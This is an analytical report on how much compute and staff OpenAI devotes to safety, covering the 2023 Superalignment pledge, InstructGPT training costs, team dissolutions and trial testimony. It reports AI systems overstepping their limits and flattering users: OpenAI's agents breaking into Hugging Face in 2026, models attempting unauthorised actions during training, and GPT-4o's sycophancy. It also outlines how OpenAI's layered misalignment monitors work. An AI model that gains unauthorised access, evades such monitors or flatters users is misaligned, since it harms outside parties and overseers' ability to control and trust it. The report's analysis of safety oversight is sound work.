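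In reply, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Neither reply, as CNN and Kahn reported them, addressed the 20% promise. A spokesperson told CNN that moving the team's members into other research groups would help OpenAI meet its superalignment goals.

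### Safety compute outside the team

OpenAI gave its answer on the 20% that summer, after Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 (US Senate, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, leaving out the promise's qualifier "secured to date". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. Because they asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could answer yes without giving one.

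Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that OpenAI would keep its promise "over multiple years". Kwon wrote that the 20% applied to the computing resources OpenAI "had secured", and he argued that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. In a post on X the next day, reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, Altman also promised at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company" and presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July.

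| Statement | 20% of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening paragraph, July 2023 | compute secured to date | – | the new team's effort |
| Announcement, later paragraph, July 2023 | compute secured to date | four years | superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | compute it had secured (at least 20%) | several years | AI safety across the company |
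| Altman's post, August 2024 | "the computing resources" (at least 20%) | – | safety efforts across the company |

OpenAI has a fair point that teams other than Superalignment could use the compute. It wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to putting them into products. If a group outside Superalignment used a million chip-hours to look for ways to supervise superhuman systems, those hours should count towards the promise. Kahn's sources might not have known about them.

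The argument is much weaker on what the compute was for. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and described the safety of current models as separate, existing work. By August 2024 Altman was writing about "safety efforts" in general. That could include testing a product before release, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, or filtering hundreds of millions of conversations. It could also include monitoring OpenAI's own agents, which the company did more of in 2026. A company could reach 20% under this definition without doing any research on superintelligence.

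The timing does not help OpenAI's case either. If other teams had been using the promised compute, that would have been the obvious answer to Kahn in May, but the company did not respond. OpenAI could also have easily supported that answer with a number, since it reassessed its compute budget every quarter and presumably knew how much each group received. Kwon and Altman gave neither the total compute for July 2023 nor the amount OpenAI had since used for safety.

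OpenAI most likely never turned the announcement into an internal budget. Kahn's source described a promise without a metric, and the company's later statements did not supply one. OpenAI may still have used a great deal of compute on safety, broadly defined. But nobody outside the company can show that it has kept the narrower promise of July 2023, which covers the four years to July 2027. Evidence from inside the team suggests that OpenAI wasn't keeping it while the team existed.

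### Testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

In a trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders. Several witnesses talked about safety teams under oath. Press coverage of their testimony included no figure for safety compute, though the full court record is much longer.

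Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave the testimony closest to the subject. Her team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that during her years there the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When OpenAI's lawyers asked whether developing AI required massive amounts of compute, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

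That exchange was about OpenAI's total compute, so it does not help establish the share that goes to safety. It does show a disagreement about the total, because her answer conflicts with the Charter's case for working at the frontier, at least for the compute that goes into products.

Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). He led the team and put his name to the promise, so he was not neutral about its importance. But if OpenAI's chief scientist held that view at the time, it is unlikely that the team was short of chips because nobody senior cared about its work. The shortage fits better with the account of Kahn's sources, who said the team lost its advocate when Sutskever stopped coming to work.

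Natasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board when the company made the promise, testified that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. The Mendocino Voice did not report any testimony from her about compute. Her doubts are relevant because the board was the obvious body inside OpenAI to check such a promise, and it depended on management for its information.

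The trial was not meant to settle these questions. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers beforehand that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The jury then found that Musk had sued too late, and the case ended without a verdict on its merits, according to AM 870 The Answer, a radio station. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

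### How much compute was at stake

Outsiders can estimate OpenAI's total compute a little better than the amount it gave to safety. Epoch AI worked out OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents the company had shown investors. The reported amounts were $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for *inference* (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute.

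The $1 billion needs adjusting because OpenAI had amortised it, spreading the cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the actual research bill for 2024 at $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion for research and development (R&D), and adding inference gives $6.8 billion in total. The total would be $7.8 billion if OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, or $5.8 billion without any adjustment.

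Epoch AI warns that the figures are not completely reliable, because the documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter. The figures are consistent with other evidence, though. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion that year and reportedly lost a lot of money, so its costs must have been well above $4 billion. The total excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

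A fifth of the $6.8 billion would have been almost $1.4 billion. At $2 an hour for an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of the period, that would have paid for about 78,000 chips running all year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, its largest model of the time, on 40,000 to 100,000 of these chips for three to five and a half months. A literal fifth of OpenAI's compute would have been comparable to giving alignment researchers the GPT-4.5 cluster for the whole year.

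It would also have been far more than OpenAI spent on the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI later put that spending at about $500 million, roughly 10% of R&D compute. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. OpenAI's leaders probably never intended to give one team of about 25 people nearly three times as much compute as those runs.

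But the promise applied to compute secured by July 2023, and no public figure exists for that. Two crude assumptions give a rough range. The low figure is one year of compute at the 2022 rate, based on the $416 million that OpenAI projected for computing and data that year. The high figure is the $10 billion that Microsoft invested in 2023, as The Mendocino Voice reported, treated as if OpenAI had committed all of it to compute by July. The table spreads a fifth of each amount evenly over four years and compares it with a fifth of actual spending in 2024.

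| 20% of | Per year | Share of OpenAI's 2024 compute |
|---|---|---|
| one year's compute at the 2022 rate, spread over four years | $21 million | 0.3% |
| Microsoft's $10 billion, spread over four years | $500 million | 7% |
| R&D compute in 2024 | $1 billion | 15% |
| all compute in 2024 | $1.36 billion | 20% |

The low figure is probably too low, since OpenAI was expanding quickly and would have had contracts running beyond a year. The high figure is certainly too high, because OpenAI also had to pay its staff. The true figure is very likely between the two, which would make the promise equal to between a third of a per cent and 7% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024.

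These amounts also help to judge the refused requests. At the low end, $21 million a year pays for about 1,200 H100s, or just under 50 for each of the 25 people on the team. A group trying to train and test large models could easily use that many. The claim that the team was too small to use its share is therefore plausible only under the largest readings of the promise.

A fixed promise has also shrunk fast relative to the company. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. With about $17 billion in 2025 and $6.8 billion in 2024, the three-year total is about $74 billion, and a fifth of that is about $15 billion. Even on the generous assumption about Microsoft's money, the 2023 promise comes to $2 billion, less than 3% of the total. Chip prices change, so dollar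 figures overstate the growth in compute in some years and understate it in others, but no plausible price correction would close the gap. The invented company doubled its compute each year, while OpenAI's spending grew about 2.7-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, the 1.3% for a single budget would be about 0.6%.

### Comparing other companies

The published spending data for OpenAI's rivals are even less useful for finding a safety share. Epoch AI has divided spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, it could not separate out staff costs. If one of these companies promised a percentage of its compute to safety, outsiders would have as much trouble checking that promise as they have had with OpenAI's.

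The same percentage of compute would also support very different amounts of research at different companies. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In December of that year, Anthropic projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. A fifth of OpenAI's compute in 2025 would have cost about $3.3 billion. To match that, Anthropic would have had to spend about a third of its $9.7 billion on compute for safety.

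## Compute used by alignment training and by monitoring

Another way to count safety compute is by its purpose, regardless of which team uses it. This would fit OpenAI's argument that groups other than the Superalignment team contributed to safety. OpenAI has published figures for two such uses: training a model to do what people want (in 2022) and monitoring models for unauthorised behaviour (in 2026).

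### What it cost to align GPT-3

The first figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI's alignment team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages rather than to help users, and it often made things up.

The team hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps. First, the contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team *fine-tuned* GPT-3 on them, meaning it trained the finished model a little further. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the team trained GPT-3 further to produce answers with higher scores. This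 last step is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

Ouyang and colleagues reported the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion calculations per second, or about 86 billion billion calculations.

| Training run, largest model | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to GPT-3's original training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's original training | 3,640 | 100% |
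| Fine-tuning on written examples | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.65% |
| Both fine-tuning runs together | 64.9 | 1.78% |

An H100 chip has a theoretical top speed of about one petaflop/s. At that speed, a single chip would need ten years for GPT-3's original training and about nine weeks for the two fine-tuning runs.

The 1.78% is the compute used for fine-tuning divided by the compute used for GPT-3's final training run. A safety share would include fine-tuning in the total, making it 64.9 out of 3,704.9, or 1.75%. Both percentages cover only the final training runs of one model, and leave out the reward model, the smaller versions of InstructGPT and any failed experiments. If the team had done nine full-size trial runs for every final one, fine-tuning would have used 18% as much compute as GPT-3's final run, although OpenAI presumably needed trial runs for GPT-3 as well.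 The figures also leave out the work of the 40 contractors, because it cost money but used hardly any chip time.

### Does that training count as safety?

Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as alignment work, and some of the results fit that description. On tasks where the model should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But it showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

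But the training also improved the product, as OpenAI's earlier work on human feedback had. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Most of the training prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models through its developer service. Almost half of the prompts in one dataset were requests to write some text, and another 11% were requests to brainstorm. Ouyang and colleagues argued that aligning existing models was then a more cost-effective investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had.

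Some people also worry that this kind of training can make a model less safe. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, attributes the flattery of a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had to withdraw one update because the flattery was so bad. The post is weak evidence about the cause, since its writer describes it as "banged out furiously" in an afternoon. Users clicking a button also differ from contractors whom OpenAI selected with a screening test, but both methods reward a model for what people like, which is not always true or good for them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

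Excluding the training just because it was profitable would, oddly, lower the safety share of a company that found a way to make its models both safer and more popular. But counting everything that makes a model follow instructions better as safety would include much of ordinary product development. The best compromise is probably to put the research that developed the method in the narrow count, and each later training run that applies it only in the broad count. The narrow count is about systems too capable for people to judge reliably, and InstructGPT's training depended on people judging the answers.

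For InstructGPT the choice hardly matters, because the share is either 1.75% or zero. It matters far more when reinforcement learning makes up a large part of a model's training, especially if the same runs teach the model to write code and to be honest about its work. OpenAI has moved in this direction. In August 2026 it wrote that it was applying its alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models, for example by training them to be more honest about their actions and limitations.

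Suppose a later model uses 100 units of compute for its original training and 50 for reinforcement learning, 5 of which go to tasks meant to teach honesty or safe behaviour.

| What counts as safety | InstructGPT | Hypothetical later model |
|---|---|---|
| None of the later training | 0% | 0% |
| Only tasks that teach honesty or safe behaviour | – | 3.3% |
| All training after the original run | 1.75% | 33% |

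The middle row is the most informative, but outsiders can't fill it in for a real model. OpenAI might also struggle to fill it in, because a reward model can score an answer for usefulness and honesty at the same time.

### The 20% monitoring overhead

OpenAI published its second compute figure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company called this a current estimate and said the figure varies a lot between training and evaluation workloads.

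The system first checks everything a model produces with detectors that use little compute. The detectors pass anything suspicious to AI reviewers, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts go to people, who can pause the work. The compute used therefore depends on how much activity the detectors pass on, which probably explains part of the variation.

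In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools, for instance to run code. It also required monitoring for any use of Astra, a stronger model that was still unreleased, with tools. The requirement did not cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations on other models or a model's initial training on text, during which it takes no actions to monitor.

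The 20% applies only to inference, even for the work it covers. In reinforcement learning, a model first attempts a task, which is inference, and the training software then uses the result to adjust the model. If the attempts took 60% of a run's compute, monitoring would increase the run's total compute by 12%.

OpenAI pays for the monitoring, and Constantin reported that the company does not plan to bill customers for it. Billing is relevant only to products, since nobody outside the company pays directly for a training run or an internal test.

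The number is easy to confuse with the 20% in the 2023 pledge. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* states that AI companies devote 20% of their resources to alignment problems, although the article explains the figure correctly.

Monitoring overhead as a share of all compute depends on how much of the compute is monitored. If a company uses 100 units of compute and monitors 30 of them, a 20% overhead on those 30 adds 6 units, which is 6% of the original total and 5.7% of the new total of 106.

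| Compute under monitoring | Overhead, relative to the original total | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 12% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 20% | 16.7% |

Even if OpenAI monitored everything at this rate, monitoring would take only a sixth of its compute. The last column is also correct for a company with no spare chips, which has to take the compute for monitoring from other work. OpenAI seems to have done this to some extent. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that "we've shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to the new monitoring systems, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. He gave no amounts there, and OpenAI did not state in its August post how much of its compute the monitoring covers.

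Monitoring could still cost a lot. If it had covered 30% of OpenAI's compute for a full year at the 2026 budget of about $50 billion, it would have cost about $2.8 billion, more than the highest estimate of the 2023 pledge's value. The 30% is hypothetical, and the real share could be much lower.

The increase in safety compute is probably somewhat less than the 20% overhead, because OpenAI was already monitoring some of this work before the breach, mainly frontier models in use inside the company and frontier reinforcement learning runs. The 20% appears to cover the whole new system, including the part that replaces this earlier monitoring.

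However, the overhead excludes much of what OpenAI lost because of the breach. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, moved work into more isolated environments and ran smaller training jobs to check its safeguards before starting its largest one. OpenAI described great cost and delays to its research but published no figure. The smaller jobs belong in a count of safety compute. The pause is harder to count, because OpenAI could have used the chips for something else in the meantime.

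### Is monitoring safety work?

Monitoring fits the narrow sense of AGI safety better than instruction training does. OpenAI uses it to look for models that gain unauthorised access, steal data or try to defeat safeguards, which is close to the definition of keeping AI systems under human control. It also does little to improve a model's answers. OpenAI arguably needs monitoring for commercial reasons too, since it could hardly keep running powerful agents after one group of them had attacked another business. But almost any precaution against a serious accident also protects the company that takes it, so excluding work for that reason would leave very little to count.

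A bigger problem is that monitoring compute grows with the activity it covers. If OpenAI runs twice as many agents, it needs about twice as much compute to monitor them. Its safety compute would double without any new alignment research, and safety's share of total compute would stay the same despite there being twice as many agents that could go wrong. Reports should therefore list compute for monitoring separately from compute for safety research.

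### How coverage widened during 2026

The monitoring requirements expanded quickly. The breach had begun in evaluations where OpenAI was not running monitors for misaligned behaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). That article summarises OpenAI's 29 October account of its monitoring, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November.

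| Date | Training and evaluation | Use inside OpenAI | Use by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | mainly frontier reinforcement learning | mainly frontier models | – |
| August 2026 | all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, from GPT-5.6 Sol's level up | all use of Astra with tools | Astra not yet released |
| October 2026 | all reinforcement learning and evaluations from Astra's level up | all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | part of it, with adjustments |
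| November 2026 | – | all deployments of frontier models with tools | frontier models in many settings |

By October OpenAI was also monitoring most work on models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* described the monitoring as covering all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. Both descriptions can be right if "frontier" means models at Astra's level, but a reader of the article could easily miss that coverage of the weaker models was incomplete.

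The November wording is vaguer about customers. OpenAI wrote that it monitors frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings". If "most" applies to the two kinds combined, OpenAI could be monitoring nearly every internal setting but only some external ones. Settings also differ in how much compute they use, and one popular product may use more chips than dozens of internal tools. The wording shows that coverage is much wider than in August, but it can't be converted into a percentage for the table of overheads.

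Running models for users took about 26% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If that share still held, and monitoring covered all customer traffic and added 20% to the compute it used, OpenAI's total compute use would rise by roughly 5%. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI mentions monitoring only for frontier models and the 20% estimate dates from before it monitored customer traffic. OpenAI also adjusted the system for outside use, which may have changed how much compute it needs.

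### Monitoring at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, describes detectors that use a model's internal activity to catch *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. These detectors use orders of magnitude less compute than having a language model read every conversation. To save compute, OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run such detectors first and more compute-intensive checks afterwards.

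These savings are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%. The detectors in the digest look for people misusing a model, usually within a conversation. OpenAI's system has to detect when an agent does something its operators never authorised, which can require reading a long record of reasoning and actions. OpenAI also starts with detectors that use little compute, so most of its 20% probably goes to the reviewers that run after them.

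Differences in efficiency make compute a poor basis for ranking the companies. Suppose two companies monitor the same amount of work and catch the same problems, but one has an overhead of 20% and the other 2%. The first would report ten times as much compute for monitoring, although its customers and the public would be no safer. If OpenAI made its monitors more efficient next year, the share of its compute that goes to safety would also fall.

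## Counts of OpenAI's safety staff by insiders, and the teams dissolved since 2024

OpenAI's researchers know which of their colleagues work on safety, so they can count them without guessing from job titles. The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. That August, he told *Fortune* that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

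### Kokotajlo's count

The count uses the narrow definition of safety, and Goldman noted separately that other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models. Her article doesn't list all 30 people, so it is unclear whether they include governance researchers such as Kokotajlo.

She did name ten people who had left: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team; OpenAI co-founder John Schulman; and Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu.

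Kokotajlo's numbers imply about 14 departures, which is fairly credible because ten of those people have been named. Even if only those ten left, OpenAI lost a third of the group. The figure of 16 remaining is less certain, because Kokotajlo had been gone for four months and probably relied on friends who still worked there. It also seems to mean 16 of the original 30, which would leave out anyone OpenAI had hired since.

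Kokotajlo did not give a total for OpenAI's staff, so the table uses both the reported headcount and Revelio Labs' count. The 30 people are all assumed to have been at OpenAI in late 2023, since he dated the exodus to 2024. Revelio Labs' mid-2024 figure is the midpoint between its totals for early and late 2024.

| | AGI safety staff | Reported headcount | Share | Revelio Labs headcount | Share |
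|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 30 | 770 | 3.9% | 3,124 | 1.0% |
| Mid-2024 | 16 | about 1,000 | 1.6% | about 4,100 | 0.4% |

The safety share falls by about 59% on both headcounts, mostly because of the departures. If all 30 had stayed, company growth would have reduced the share only from 3.9% to 3.0% on the reported headcount.

The mid-2024 share could be too low or too high. If OpenAI had hired ten new AGI safety researchers by August, the share would be 2.6%. But the company was growing fast, and if it already had 1,500 employees by then, 16 people would be only 1.1%. Even the 3.9% for late 2023 is slightly below the 4% to 10% that best fits the evidence for 2018 and 2019.

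Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI moved towards products. He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. If he was right, counts of published papers from this period would understate how much of this research OpenAI was doing.

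His explanation is less certain than his numbers. Leike publicly gave safety as his reason for leaving, but people also change jobs for money, interesting work or a smaller company. Some of the work also continued elsewhere. Schulman left for Anthropic, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, so his departure reduced OpenAI's safety staff but not necessarily the number of people working on safety worldwide.

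An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial. In the remarks Goldman quoted, OpenAI did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer its own. The data company Glass.ai made an outside estimate for 2026 by counting safety staff at four AI companies.

### How the safety teams changed

In 2022 OpenAI had an alignment team under Leike and a trust and safety division that dealt with misuse of its products. The head of that division, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. By December OpenAI had stopped looking for a successor and divided safety among three teams, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which summarised a report by The Information. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment on AI much smarter than people, and Preparedness on testing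 models for severe risks. Superalignment had existed since July, so only the other two could have replaced the old division.

Two more groups were active in 2024. Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, which worked on policies to help OpenAI and society at large (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). That September, OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote its stated mission (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). Neither group fits neatly into a narrow count of AGI safety researchers. AGI Readiness, for example, was particularly worried that a few companies would control most of the world's AI capability (Piedmont Exedra).

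The table shows what happened to these teams. A dash means that no reliable figure or explanation is available.

| Date | Change | Reported size | Where the staff went | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment | about 25 | other research groups; both leaders resigned | the move would help it meet its superalignment goals |
| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness | – | they could look for other jobs at OpenAI; Brundage left | – |
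| February 2026 (reported) | OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment | 7 | other teams; its leader became "chief futurist" | – |
| July 2026 | OpenAI put its safety teams under a joint head of research and safety | – | they got a new chain of command; the head of safety systems left | faster training and releases put more demands on safety |
| August 2026 (reported) | OpenAI split Preparedness work among existing teams, but denies disbanding the team | – | senior staff in existing teams took over its subjects | "streamlining" |

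*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had given the team's members other roles. A team of seven would have been about 0.2% of the 4,500 employees OpenAI reportedly had the following month, so closing it hardly changed the share of employees working on safety.

The July 2026 change was larger, although it did not close a team. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. According to WIRED, OpenAI's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

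### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this to The Next Web, which had published *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). They said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

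In both accounts, senior people in separate teams are responsible for separate risks. The accounts differ mainly on whether this arrangement still counts as one team. OpenAI had been moving toward it for over a year. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work. But in February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of Preparedness, so it evidently still saw a use for the role.

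Press reports also differ on whether anyone lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* called the change "staff cuts", while The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The Next Web's description is probably better, since Engadget also reported that senior staff in other teams had taken over the work. Neither article gives the team's size, so readers cannot calculate from them how much the share of OpenAI's staff working on safety changed.

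### What happens to people when a team closes

Closing a team does not remove its members from the company, but it does not guarantee that they keep doing the same work either. Preparedness had three heads who moved to other jobs inside OpenAI:

- Aleksander Mądry moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024.
- Joaquin Quiñonero Candela became a self-described intern in 2025 on a team that applies AI to healthcare. OpenAI said he would probably stay involved in preparedness in some way.
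- Scandinaro moved in 2026 to studying the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

None of these moves reduced OpenAI's headcount. Scandinaro's new job still fits the narrow definition of AGI safety, but Candela's mostly doesn't, and Mądry's probably doesn't. Obsolete reported the first two moves, and The Next Web reported the third.

A reassignment can also come shortly before a departure. Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, became chief futurist in early 2026 and had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A February count of the team's retained members would have included him.

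The size of the loss therefore depends on what one measures. Suppose a company closes a safety team of ten. Two people leave the company, three do safety work full time on other teams, three spend half their time on it, and two move to product work.

| What one counts | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the safety team | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| People still at the company | 10 | 8 | 2 |
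| People who do any safety work | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Full-time posts' worth of safety work | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The last row is the most useful for estimating safety's share of staff, but it requires knowing how people spend their time. A reassigned researcher has a new manager, who may care more about the next product than about a long-term safety project. The researcher may also find it harder to get chips. Superalignment already had trouble getting them when it had its own leaders, and received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to a *New Yorker* report summarised by Tech Brew.

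Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. A product team that gains a safety researcher may also start taking safety more seriously, and safety work could then grow without more people holding safety titles.

A list of closures is also biased because it leaves out new teams and hires. OpenAI announced Mission Alignment only a month before AGI Readiness ended. A fair count of teams would include both events, but it would still be a poor guide to staffing without the size of each team.

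### Separate or integrated safety teams

OpenAI's main argument for integration is that safety researchers can change more if they are involved from the start. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often.

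This is a reasonable argument. If a separate team first examines a model two weeks before launch, it may have to choose between small fixes and a costly delay. A researcher who helps design the training could remove the problem months earlier. The Next Web added that warnings sent to a central risk team can end up filed and forgotten, and that many security organisations have moved specialists closer to engineers for this reason.

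Critics worry that integration weakens the people whose job is to object. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that staff who mainly thought about AGI safety and preparedness were being "increasingly marginalized". Leike told the *Financial Times* in 2026 that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, repeating his 2024 complaint. *The Next Web* argued that a named team had made it clear who was responsible for identifying a catastrophic risk, and that no single team now had the whole picture.

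The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs. Designing safer training probably benefits from integration, because it requires constant access to the model and the people building it. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release benefits from independence, because the people building it want to release it. A company could integrate the first job and keep the second separate.

OpenAI has done this to some extent. In April 2025 it put governance of its safety work under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose leaders serve one-year terms. The committee still existed in October 2026, but its 2025 chair, Sandhini Agarwal, left the company in July 2026, and the committee's power depends on whether executives follow its advice. Glaese's background in alignment may reassure some critics, but she is now responsible for both research progress and safety, which can conflict.

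There is little evidence so far on which structure works better at OpenAI. In early August 2026, days after the reported end of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities, which suggests the company could still restrain itself without a central team. However, The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed who made the decision, and former Preparedness staff may have done much of the underlying testing. The Hugging Face breach is no better as evidence, because it happened in the same month as the reorganisation.

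Spreading safety work across other teams also makes its share of staff time harder to measure. Outsiders can at least ask how many people are on a separate safety team. If 200 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do as much safety work as 20 full-time researchers, but a count of job titles would miss all of it. OpenAI could address this by publishing an estimate of staff time spent on safety, without revealing anything about its models.

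### Counting names in contributor lists

Another method uses the credits in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, which list contributors by the kind of work they did. One can count each person named under the alignment and safety headings once, then divide by the number of people on the whole list.

This counts contributions to one model, not full-time posts. A person who tested GPT-4 for dangerous answers for a week can appear alongside someone who worked on its safety for a year. The headings also mix different kinds of work. One combines reinforcement learning with alignment, so it includes people who mainly made the model more useful.

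Counting entries, people or full-time posts can give very different totals. Suppose a list names 300 people and has 60 entries under safety headings. If 20 of those entries are repeated names, 40 people contributed to safety, or 13% of the list. If ten of them worked on safety full time and the other 30 spent a tenth of their time on it, their work adds up to 13 full-time posts, or 4% of the list.

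The method can also miss people, because researchers who work on controlling future systems may contribute nothing to the model OpenAI is about to release. A team like Superalignment could therefore be largely absent from the credits. The lists are a particularly poor way to measure a trend, because OpenAI does not use the same headings for every model, and a change of heading could easily look like a change in staffing.

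Credits are more useful for following individuals. OpenAI's 2021 paper on summarising books has seven authors, at least three of whom (Paul Christiano, Leike and Wu) had left by August 2024. Their departures support Kokotajlo's account of an experienced group breaking up, but don't show whether OpenAI replaced them.

### Sworn evidence in *Musk v. Altman*

The press coverage of the 2026 trial contains no count of safety staff. The most relevant witness was Rosie Campbell of AGI Readiness. OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, and members could look for other jobs in the company. Campbell saw no openings for the work she wanted, so she left, according to The Mendocino Voice. She testified that it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done".

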